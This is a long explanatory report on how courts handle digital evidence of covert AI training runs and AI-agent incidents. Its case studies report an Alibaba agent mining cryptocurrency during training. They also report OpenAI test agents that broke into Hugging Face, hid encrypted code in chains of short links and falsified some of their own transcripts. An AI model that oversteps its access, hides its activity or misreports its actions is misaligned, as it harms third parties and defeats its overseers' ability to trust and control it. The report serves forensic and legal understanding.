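| 4 | 22 January, 14:30 | FBI examiner | Took drive 12 from the evidence room, found the seal intact and checked the hash | 5be0… |
| 5 | 22 January, 15:05 | FBI examiner | Converted a working copy to a spreadsheet; noted the software version | d81f… |
| 6 | 12 February, 18:20 | FBI examiner | Received the provider's copy under a court order; the shutdown entry was the same | 77a2… |

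Line 1 records what the analyst collected and its starting hash. Line 2 shows that the stored copy is the same. Nobody recorded who took the drive to the evidence room between lines 3 and 4. A defence lawyer will ask about those three days, but the matching hash shows that the file didn't change. The new hash in line 5 is harmless because the examiner kept the original. The provider's file in line 6 has a different hash because it is a separate export, but it independently supports the university's version.

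A gap before the first hash is more serious. If the analyst had left the export in a shared folder and hashed it only on 19 January, the hash could not show whether the file had changed in the previous 45 days. The judge would probably still admit the log and let the jury decide how far to trust it, especially if it matched the provider's copy or signed log files. A judge is likely to exclude a file if nothing reliable connects it to the account, or if there is real evidence of tampering and no clean copy. A screenshot from the researcher's rival, with no original to compare it to, could fail on both grounds.

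A defence lawyer could also claim that somebody used AI to fabricate the log. The federal judiciary's evidence committee has a working draft of a new Rule 901(c) for such claims. Furman (2026), the committee's chair, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the defence would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the log was fabricated. The prosecutor would then have to persuade the judge that the log is more likely than not authentic, and testimony from a witness who recognised it would not normally be enough.

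*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the committee's reporter has suggested a list of warning signs, including inconsistent timestamps, custody gaps that would allow tampering, and a converted file with no original. An investigator who lost the original behind line 5 would therefore give the defence a useful argument. The committee has not approved the draft, partly because such disputes seem rare so far. Of 931 federal judges who answered a survey in 2026, 15 had seen a party challenge a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake.

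### The test for experts

The jury may need help understanding a log, even if the log is genuine. Anyone who uses specialised knowledge to explain it is an expert under Rule 702, including an FBI agent who offers no opinion about guilt. Prosecutors must tell the defence in advance what the expert will say.

Rule 702 requires the side that calls an expert to show that it is more likely than not that:

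- the testimony will help the jury
- it rests on sufficient facts or data
- the methods are reliable
- the expert applied them reliably to this case

A 2023 amendment added the words "more likely than not". Furman explains that many courts had been leaving these requirements to the jury, although the judge is supposed to decide them first.

*Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) lists factors that help judges assess a method, including whether anyone has tested it, whether other specialists have reviewed it, what its error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether it is generally accepted. No single factor is decisive. In *Sterlingov*, for example, the judge admitted the blockchain tracing even though nobody had compiled an error rate.

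The last column here is a prediction, since no published ruling seems to have tested the methods in the last two rows.

| Method | Testing and error rate | Acceptance | Likely ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching file hashes | Extensive tests; an accidental match is practically impossible | Universal | Admit |
| Estimating FLOP from GPU-hours | Anyone can repeat the sum; the error depends on the assumed speed | The formula is in wide use | Admit, as a check on other evidence |
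| Testing whether two models share an origin | Good results on public models; an exact false-positive rate only for the simple version | New | Probably admit, if the expert also tests unrelated models |
| Detecting training from telemetry | Good laboratory results; error rate unknown on the defendant's machines | New | Uncertain |

An expert could make a court more likely to accept a training detector by testing it on known jobs on the same type of server, including innocent jobs that look like training. The opinion "these readings are consistent with training" is easier to defend than "these readings prove training". With 98 GB files appearing every 133.5 minutes, prosecutors may not need the stronger claim.

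Courts also limit how experts can use other people's findings. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court stopped a forensic expert from passing on an absent analyst's findings as the basis for an opinion. Furman reports that most lower courts now seem to bar experts from relying on such findings at all, though courts are split. An American examiner could use the Malaysian company's automatic network records, but if the examiner relied on an engineer's written opinion of what those records meant, the engineer might have to testify.

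### When an AI system sorts the logs

If an AI system picks 300 suspicious entries out of 200,000, its reliability matters more or less depending on what the prosecution presents to the jury. If an examiner reads the 300 entries and the prosecutor shows them to the jury, the AI was just a search tool, though the defence can still ask what was in the other 199,700. If the examiner testifies that the entries show a covert training run because the AI classified them that way, the AI's method has to meet Rule 702.

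The case is harder when an ordinary police officer reads out the AI's answer. The legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin argues that no federal rule directly prevents this, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). He would treat an AI system's statements as hearsay, which would exclude many of them but admit those that fit an exception.

In August 2025, the evidence committee proposed a different solution, Rule 707, which would have applied Rule 702's reliability requirements to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert. The proposal received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (Williams, 2026) reports that the Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal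 addressed speculative future needs. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association replied that prosecutors and others were already presenting AI output without experts. Most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad.

In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule but didn't send it out for comment. The new draft covers only artificial intelligence, requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its answer. In exceptional cases a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. In September, the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure (2026) still listed the rule as under consideration, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if the committee published the new draft in August 2027,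 on the usual timetable it would take effect in December 2029 at the earliest.

The new draft defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it would cover software that flags "suspected training" but not an ordinary audit log.

Work by Vela and Pellicer illustrates why judges should ask about such software. They built a forensic classifier for network traffic that did well on standard test data. When they tried it on a real recording, it classified all the legitimate traffic as malicious because of an unnoticed fault in their training process. After they fixed the fault, it recognised about 87% of the legitimate traffic. At that error rate, 100,000 innocent entries would produce about 13,000 false alarms.

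They also keep a fixed copy of the classifier and check its hash before each use, so that an expert can show which version produced a result. That may be impossible with a hosted model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that the provider can update the model without notice, after which nobody can repeat the test. Examiners should therefore save the model's version, instructions, settings, input and complete output, and check every important entry themselves. They should take the same care when writing the report. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* covers a multimillion-dollar lawsuit in which an expert had used ChatGPT to help with his report.

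### England: the presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to prove that it was. Parliament repealed that requirement because it was burdensome even for simple machines.

The Post Office cases showed the weakness of the presumption. Courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, many on evidence from an accounting system called Horizon, which could show shortfalls that did not exist. The defendants needed evidence of faults to challenge the presumption, but the Post Office and Horizon's supplier, Fujitsu, held most of it. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

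The barrister Paul Marshall and colleagues (2021) proposed that anyone relying on computer evidence should first disclose the system's known errors, security reviews and records of changes. If these revealed a problem, that party would have to prove that the problem had not affected the evidence. The Ministry of Justice asked for views on reform between January and April 2025. It wanted to focus on evidence that software generates and leave out ordinary digital material such as text messages. At the end of 2025 the presumption that computers work correctly was still the law, so anyone preparing an English case should check whether that has changed.

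For now, an English prosecutor could rely on the presumption for the shutdown entry, but would still be wise to get the provider's fault reports for 21 September, because the defence is likely to ask for them. Automatic output is not hearsay in England either. But if its accuracy depends on information that a person supplied, the prosecutor must prove that the information was accurate. For example, if a project appears in a log as "climate model" because the researcher typed those words, the label is not proof of the project's real purpose.

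### Germany: judges weigh the evidence freely

Germany has no equivalent of the American certificates. Under section 261 of its Code of Criminal Procedure, judges decide what they believe based on everything they heard at the trial. They must investigate the facts themselves, can appoint an expert, and must give written reasons that an appeal court can examine. A three-day custody gap would therefore give them one reason to doubt the log but would not formally prevent them from using it.

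German courts normally accept a measurement from an approved speed camera without examining the device from scratch, unless there are specific signs of a fault. In 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that drivers must in principle have access to existing measurement data outside the court file so they can look for such signs. Courts might eventually treat a well-known provider's audit log similarly, but an expert would need to fully explain a new tool for detecting AI training.

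### Evidence obtained unlawfully or from abroad

US courts normally exclude evidence that the government found through an unconstitutional search. The rule doesn't cover searches by private parties acting on their own, so prosecutors can often use files that a private university found in its own account, even if its staff broke a contract to look at them. A state university is part of the government, so the defence has more grounds to challenge evidence from its searches.

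Defendants can challenge evidence only for violations of their own rights. If police unlawfully searched a GPU broker's laptop, the researcher generally couldn't keep out what they found. Courts may also admit evidence if officers reasonably relied on a warrant that turned out to be defective. The statute on preservation letters and cloud records doesn't provide for exclusion, so breaching it keeps evidence out of a criminal trial only if the breach also violates the Constitution.

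American courts usually admit evidence that foreign police find, even if the police broke their own country's law. The main exceptions are joint searches with US agents and conduct that would shock a court's conscience. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from a search. A researcher in Singapore who works with a US university could cite that connection to argue for more protection.

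Foreign business records need their own certificate in a criminal case. Under 18 U.S.C. § 3505, someone at the Malaysian company would have to confirm facts similar to those in a 902(11) certificate, in a document that would subject the signer to criminal punishment in Malaysia if it were false. US courts usually can't compel a foreign engineer to attend the trial, so prosecutors may have to ask permission to question the engineer abroad and record the answers.

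English judges have discretion to exclude unlawfully obtained evidence if using it would make the trial unfair. A separate law generally bans the use of intercepted communications as evidence. After French police hacked EncroChat, an encrypted phone network, in 2020, the English Court of Appeal allowed the messages as evidence because police had copied them from storage and not while the phones were transmitting them. On the same basis, a court could allow a checkpoint copied from a disk but exclude a copy of the traffic between GPU servers.

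Germany's highest criminal court also allowed EncroChat evidence, after weighing the intrusion against the seriousness of the crimes. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that a criminal court must disregard evidence received under a European Investigation Order if the defendant can't comment on it effectively and the evidence is likely to have a decisive influence. An EU court could therefore disregard the training logs if an investigator refuses to explain how a foreign agency got them.

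### The defence's best arguments

Even if the court admits the log, the jury must still be sure of guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the defence needs only one explanation that the prosecution can't rule out.

**The defense may argue that somebody stole the login.** This is probably its best argument, because the log identifies only the login, not the person who used it. The prosecution can best reply by connecting the login to the researcher's devices and money. The internet provider's records may trace the Singapore IP address to the researcher's home, and the laptop may contain the access key and the wallet that paid for the GPUs. Examiners should also check the laptop for malware, since an intruder could have controlled it remotely.

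**The defence may argue that another customer on the same hardware did it.** Isolation between customers can fail. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in Nvidia's container software that let a malicious container take over its server. The argument is strongest where a provider runs several customers' containers on one machine. In the example, the researcher rented eight whole servers, so the provider's records should show that no other customers were using them. A break-in might explain strange files on a server, but it wouldn't explain a shutdown request made with the researcher's login unless the intruder also stole the login.

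If the defence argues that the clocks were wrong, the prosecution can compare records from organisations that keep their own time. Suppose the provider logged the shutdown at 14:07:32 and the experiment tracker received its last measurement at 14:07:30. If one clock had been an hour off, the two records would be about an hour apart. A suspect could change the clock on a rented server but not those of the provider, the tracking company and the university's sign-in system.

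**The defence may argue that investigators kept only what helped them.** A good answer is an unfiltered export and a list of what nobody could recover. Here the log for 2–5 September had expired, and the prosecution should admit this. US prosecutors must also disclose evidence that favours the defence. Proposed changes to Criminal Rule 17, which the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure approved in 2026, are meant to make it easier for both sides to obtain documents from third parties.

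**An AI agent acted without instruction.** If the researcher told a coding agent to "improve the model" and it rented 64 GPUs by itself, the researcher may not have intended any fraud. Prosecutors would need the agent's instructions, its record of actions and any approvals. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that such systems can behave differently each time, so running the agent again may not reproduce what it did. The researcher's later conduct may be better evidence. Someone who checked the training graphs for 19 days, paid the bill and copied out the weights can hardly claim not to have known about the run. But if the agent also wrote the false quota request, that conduct wouldn't prove that the researcher knew the request was false.

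### When evidence is lost

Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that hasn't started yet, carries up to 20 years in prison under 18 U.S.C. § 1519. Prosecutors must prove the intent to obstruct. A program that automatically deleted old checkpoints during training would be little evidence of that intent, but deleting the last checkpoint by hand an hour after a call from the university would be much stronger evidence.

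A defendant has limited remedies if the police lose evidence. Under *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), police who lose material that merely might have helped the defence violate the US Constitution only if they acted in bad faith. The rule is stricter on the police if the material's value to the defence was obvious before the loss and the defendant can't get anything comparable. A judge may also tell the jury about the loss. In England, a judge can stop the case if the missing evidence makes a fair trial impossible.

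The university could face penalties too if the dispute led to a civil lawsuit. Federal Civil Rule 37(e) applies when a party should have kept electronic data for a lawsuit but lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and nobody can restore or replace it. The judge can order measures to repair the harm. Only a party that meant to deprive the other side of the data risks the most severe measures, such as losing the case or an instruction that the jury may assume the data was unfavourable. The university couldn't have saved log entries that expired before it discovered the run, but it would have more trouble explaining why it let the 21 September entry expire two weeks after the discovery.

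## What has the evidence looked like in real cases?

Real cases are messier than the invented one, and none of the four described here is a prosecution that rests mainly on cloud records of a covert training run. Two are American criminal cases, one about documents taken from Google and the other about servers allegedly diverted to China. The other two are incidents in which AI agents misused computers without being told to. Neither was prosecuted, but the companies involved explained how they traced the activity, which prosecutors rarely do before a trial. The closest conviction for stolen computing is still that of Charles Parks, who used it to mine cryptocurrency.

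### Documents taken from Google: *United States v. Ding*

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The jury reached its verdict in three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), but the espionage convictions stood for less than seven months.

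Prosecutors said that Ding copied confidential Google documents into the Apple Notes app and then uploaded them as PDFs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) summarises trial evidence that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages to his personal Google cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, then downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned from Google. Bloomberg Government reports that the copying took place over 18 months ending in April 2023, so he may have started copying before he started uploading.

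Copying through a notes app defeats a simple search by hash, so investigators have to compare the text itself with the original.

The 2024 indictment alleges that Google became suspicious in early December 2023, when it detected new uploads that Ding had made from China. He told a company investigator that he had made them because he wanted evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted any Google information he held. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of another company. It then searched its records of his network activity and found earlier uploads going back to May 2022. The newest of these was about eight months old by then, so logs kept for only 90 days would no longer have shown any of them.

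Google's door records were misleading. According to the indictment, camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google building in December 2023, while Ding was in China. Badge records and audit logs show which badge or login was used, but not who used it. Without the footage, the badge record could even have helped Ding by suggesting that he was in California and that somebody else was using his login in China.

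The link to Ding was unusually strong because the cloud account was his own, and he had told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. His lawyer therefore argued that the documents did not meet the definition of a trade secret. The jury had to mark on its verdict form which ones did.

Proving the foreign-government element was harder. Prosecutors pointed to investor presentations in which Ding emphasised China's national AI policies, and to his application to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's city government. On 20 August 2026 a federal judge threw out part of the conviction, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported that the judge acquitted Ding of espionage but upheld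 the theft convictions. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. File records can show what somebody took and when, but they are much weaker evidence of whom the theft was meant to help.

The remaining counts carry up to ten years in prison each, and Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US State Department sanctioned his company and four entities linked to a Chinese start-up investor. Sanctions don't require proof beyond reasonable doubt, so they don't strengthen the criminal findings. China Money Network's report on the sanctions still described him as convicted of economic espionage two months after he was acquitted of it, so it's worth checking the later rulings before citing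 the case.

The charges didn't require proof that anyone had trained a model with Google's technology. To prove a training run, prosecutors would have had to look for computing bills, telemetry and checkpoints at Ding's company in China.

### Servers allegedly diverted to China: *United States v. Liaw*

In a case that is still mostly allegation, federal prosecutors in New York in March 2026 charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, along with an employee, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, and an outside broker, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026) puts the value of the servers in the alleged scheme at $2.5 billion.

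On 8 December prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces an earlier one. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) says it adds a defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, and alleges that some of the diversion was for the Singapore company Megaspeed and its customers. Shao, Liaw and Chang each face three counts of conspiracy: to violate the Export Control Reform Act, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026).

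All three counts are for conspiracy, so prosecutors must prove an unlawful agreement and what each defendant knew, but not where every server ended up or what it computed. The public allegations therefore concern orders, shipments and messages. Prosecutors allege that Liaw instructed a broker to use a Japanese front company to buy more than 1,000 servers and ship them to Megaspeed. Shao allegedly financed purchases and used his own companies to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China.

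Purchase orders and shipping papers can show that the Japanese company was the nominal buyer and that the servers went elsewhere, but not that Liaw knew why. Prosecutors have text messages as evidence of that. In April 2025, according to Farrell, Liaw thanked Shao for "bringing big business", and in another exchange that month he referred to the "Megaspeed boss".

The thanks alone prove little, since a salesman could send the same message about a lawful order. The reference to Megaspeed is more useful, because it suggests that Liaw knew of Shao's connection to the company. But Megaspeed is in Singapore, and Liaw could have known that it was the customer without knowing that the servers would go on to China. Prosecutors will need other messages, or a witness, to prove that he knew. Texts tend to survive, because each one is normally on two phones and one person can't delete both copies.

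Sun could be such a witness. He and Liaw pleaded not guilty in April, but in September Sun signed a plea agreement. If he testifies, the defence will probably argue that he hopes for a shorter sentence. By itself, his agreement proves nothing about the other defendants.

According to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), the scheme allegedly used replica servers to satisfy US inspectors after the real ones had gone to China. An inspector who only counts servers can't detect that. A check that requires the operator to switch on a random sample of the servers and display the GPUs' serial numbers would be much harder to fake.

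Power records might also have helped. If 1,000 servers had eight GPUs each, and each GPU drew 700 watts like an H100:

1,000 × 8 × 700 W = 5.6 megawatts

If a site drew almost no power, the company would have to explain how it could be using that many servers there. This check doesn't work if the company says the servers are in storage, because unplugged servers draw no power either.

Cloud logs would help little with the central question of where the hardware went. They would matter more if the servers had stayed outside China and Chinese customers had used them remotely, the kind of arrangement the November 2026 chip rule addresses. Network addresses in the logs might show a server's location, but the company that ran the servers would hold those logs and may not want to hand them over.

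Farrell does not explain what first alerted investigators. Liaw is awaiting trial, and no jury has weighed the evidence about the messages, the alleged front company or the replica servers.

### Alibaba's ROME agent

In late 2025, research teams at Alibaba trained ROME, an experimental AI agent for writing and running code. During training, it tried to mine cryptocurrency on its developers' servers. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that it had no explicit instruction to do so.

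The first sign came from outside the training program, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*. The team initially suspected an ordinary security failure, such as weak network settings or a break-in, according to Crypto News Australia's *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training*. It changed its mind when the same violations recurred in several training runs.

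According to the team's technical paper, the researchers settled the question by comparing the times of the firewall alerts with the servers' telemetry and records of the agent's training. They trained the agent by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and is rewarded for its better attempts. The suspicious traffic coincided with particular attempts in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the model's logs contained the steps that had caused the traffic.

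An invented example shows how much a match in time is worth. Suppose the agent was running code 5% of the time and all 12 firewall alerts fell within those periods. If the alerts had nothing to do with the agent, and each was independent, the chance of this would be:

0.05¹² ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁶

But firewall alerts often come in bursts. If the 12 alerts came from only three separate bursts, the right calculation is:

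0.05³ = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000

That is still good evidence, but it is far weaker, and an expert who treated every alert as independent would badly mislead a court. A match in time also can't rule out every other cause. If an intruder had hidden mining software in the container image, the traffic would appear only when the agent's containers were running, as it did here. The logged commands distinguish the agent's own actions from hidden software.

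Without those training records, an investigator would probably have suspected a hacker or a dishonest employee, because the firewall alone could identify the servers and the traffic but not what had started that traffic.

The public account includes neither the raw alerts nor the matching commands, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. It also gives no payout address or amount mined, so they can't tell how much computing the agent diverted or whether it earned any coins. A prosecutor would need those details to value the loss, but here the agent's developer owned the servers, and no outside victim lost any computing.

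### Rebuilding the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face didn't know at first who was responsible. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said that an autonomous system had carried out the attack. The company said it didn't know which model was behind the attack and had informed the police.

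Hugging Face's monitoring system uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of alerts revealed the intrusion. The company then had to work out what the intruder had done. Its later timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, explains how, in a summary that Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes at length:

1. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from a code sandbox on another company's platform. A sandbox is an isolated environment for running programs, and the agents had been using this one as a base.
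2. It decoded most of the programs in those logs, which the agents had split into pieces and encrypted.
3. It matched the commands to its own platform logs.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay, gives a total of 17,613 actions in about 6,280 groups. They run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, an average of one action every 22 seconds. The total includes the agents' preparations on the outside sandbox before they first got into Hugging Face's servers.

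The two sets of logs support each other, because the sandbox logs contain the commands and the platform logs show their effect on Hugging Face's servers. If the case went to court, Hugging Face would have to explain who had authorised it to collect logs from somebody else's sandbox, and ideally show hashes from that day. Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions, but some logs are missing, so the real total must be higher if any of those logs recorded other actions.

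### Why some AI tools refused to help

Reading 17,613 actions at ten seconds each would take one person about 49 hours, before any analysis. Hugging Face first tried to do this work with leading AI models through their makers' commercial services. The services' safety filters blocked the requests because attack logs are full of working attack commands, and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

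The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese developer Zhipu, and ran it on its own servers. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days, and that running the model there kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems.

It advises choosing and testing a local model before an incident, which seems right. Sending evidence to an outside AI service also adds another holder to the chain of custody. Someone still has to check the local model's findings. This is easy for a decoded program, because anyone can repeat the decoding, but harder for a judgment that a command was only a decoy.

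### Linking the attack to OpenAI

OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered OpenAI's link to the intrusion only when they shared information. On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual requests in its research systems. Willison (2026) describes what followed in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials during its investigation, asked Hugging Face to revoke them, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

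In its technical report, OpenAI describes three matches:

- OpenAI had preserved files from a storage account that the agents used on another company's service, and found the credentials there. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack.
- The name of an OpenAI server appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
- The same storage account appeared in both investigations.

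The credentials alone would not have been conclusive, because some of those the agents used were already public and two unrelated intruders could have found the same ones. The server's name is harder to explain as a coincidence. An attacker who knew the name could have planted it to frame OpenAI, but the match with OpenAI's own records makes that very unlikely.

OpenAI also rebuilt its compromised machines, which is normal after an intrusion but destroys evidence unless somebody has copied the disks.

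Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Act's access offences require a knowing or intentional act, and OpenAI says its models' actions were unintended, so it would probably rely on the defence that an AI agent acted alone. Prosecutors would then look at what the staff knew beforehand. OpenAI's report says that on 27 June responders traced suspicious network activity to a test of the agents and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July the responders found that somebody had gained administrator access to a server the agents used, and they took the server offline and preserved its storage. The tests resumed on 7 July. Those records could support an accusation of carelessness, but they don't show that anyone wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face.

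### What came out later

Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

Hugging Face had inferred from its logs that the agents wanted to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR read the agents' reasoning in the transcripts and concluded that they mainly wanted to understand how the automatic scoring worked. Both explanations fit the same break-in, so it would have been hard to determine the motive from the company's logs.

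The agents had been trying to falsify their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications, which showed a different command from the one that had run. If that rate held for all 1,300, about 90 would be affected. Investigators who rely on an agent's transcript should therefore compare it with records the agent could not alter, such as the victim's platform logs. The same applies in a criminal case if a suspect blames a coding agent and offers its transcript as proof.

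METR also notes that its data left out a small part of the activity and that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI chose the period for the review. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives this as 7 to 13 July. METR says that the period officially began on 26 June, but that nearly all the transcripts it reviewed were from 7 July or later. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, although METR says that, apart from what the report notes, it removed nothing important to the conclusions. OpenAI, which ran the agents, thus held the best evidence and decided how much of it outsiders saw. It supplied a fuller set of transcripts only after METR pointed out gaps.

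Another large set of evidence had been public all along. On 25 September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* described how outside researchers had found it while investigating the agents' attempts to use a start-up's product. The agents had stored code in nearly a million web addresses at a link-shortening service. Each link contained a fragment of code and pointed to the next. The researchers followed the chains and decoded more than 80,000 programs. One program scanned Hugging Face's internal network, and another chain referred to an internal OpenAI server, which suggested a connection to the July attack.

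Hugging Face had known that the agents used link shorteners, but not about this list of addresses. It told the researchers that it already had the same programs. If so, the discovery adds little to what Hugging Face knew, but it gives outsiders a copy that came from neither company. The links had stayed online for more than two months, although the service could presumably have deleted them at any time. In a criminal investigation, the service should have received a preservation request in July.

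| Source of evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logs from the outside sandbox | Commands the agents ran | Hugging Face recovered only some |
| Hugging Face's platform logs | What happened on its servers | Don't show why the agents acted |
| Files from the shared storage account | Stolen credentials; a link between the two investigations | The account's login details had leaked publicly, so others could have used it |
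| OpenAI's messages and transcripts | Agents' plans and reasoning | Some activity missing; false in places |
| Public short links | Code the agents tried to run | Don't show whether it worked |

### The four cases compared

| | Ding | Liaw and others | ROME | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First suspicion** | Uploads from China, according to the indictment | Unclear from press accounts | Firewall alerts | Alerts at Hugging Face; later, a separate alert at OpenAI |
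| **Surviving records** | Google's network history; personal cloud account; camera footage | Text messages; alleged orders and shipments | Firewall alerts; telemetry; training records | Logs, files and transcripts from several companies; public links |
| **Link to a person or company** | His own account and his statements to investors | Alleged messages and front companies | Commands in the agent's logs; servers its developers were using | Matching credentials, server name and storage account |
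| **Missing or weak** | Proof of intentional collusion with the Chinese government | Public evidence of what the servers computed; any test at trial | Raw logs; amount mined | Some agent activity; fully reliable transcripts |
| **Court findings** | Guilty of trade-secret theft; acquitted of espionage; appeal pending | No trial yet; Sun signed a plea agreement | None; not a prosecution | None; not a prosecution |
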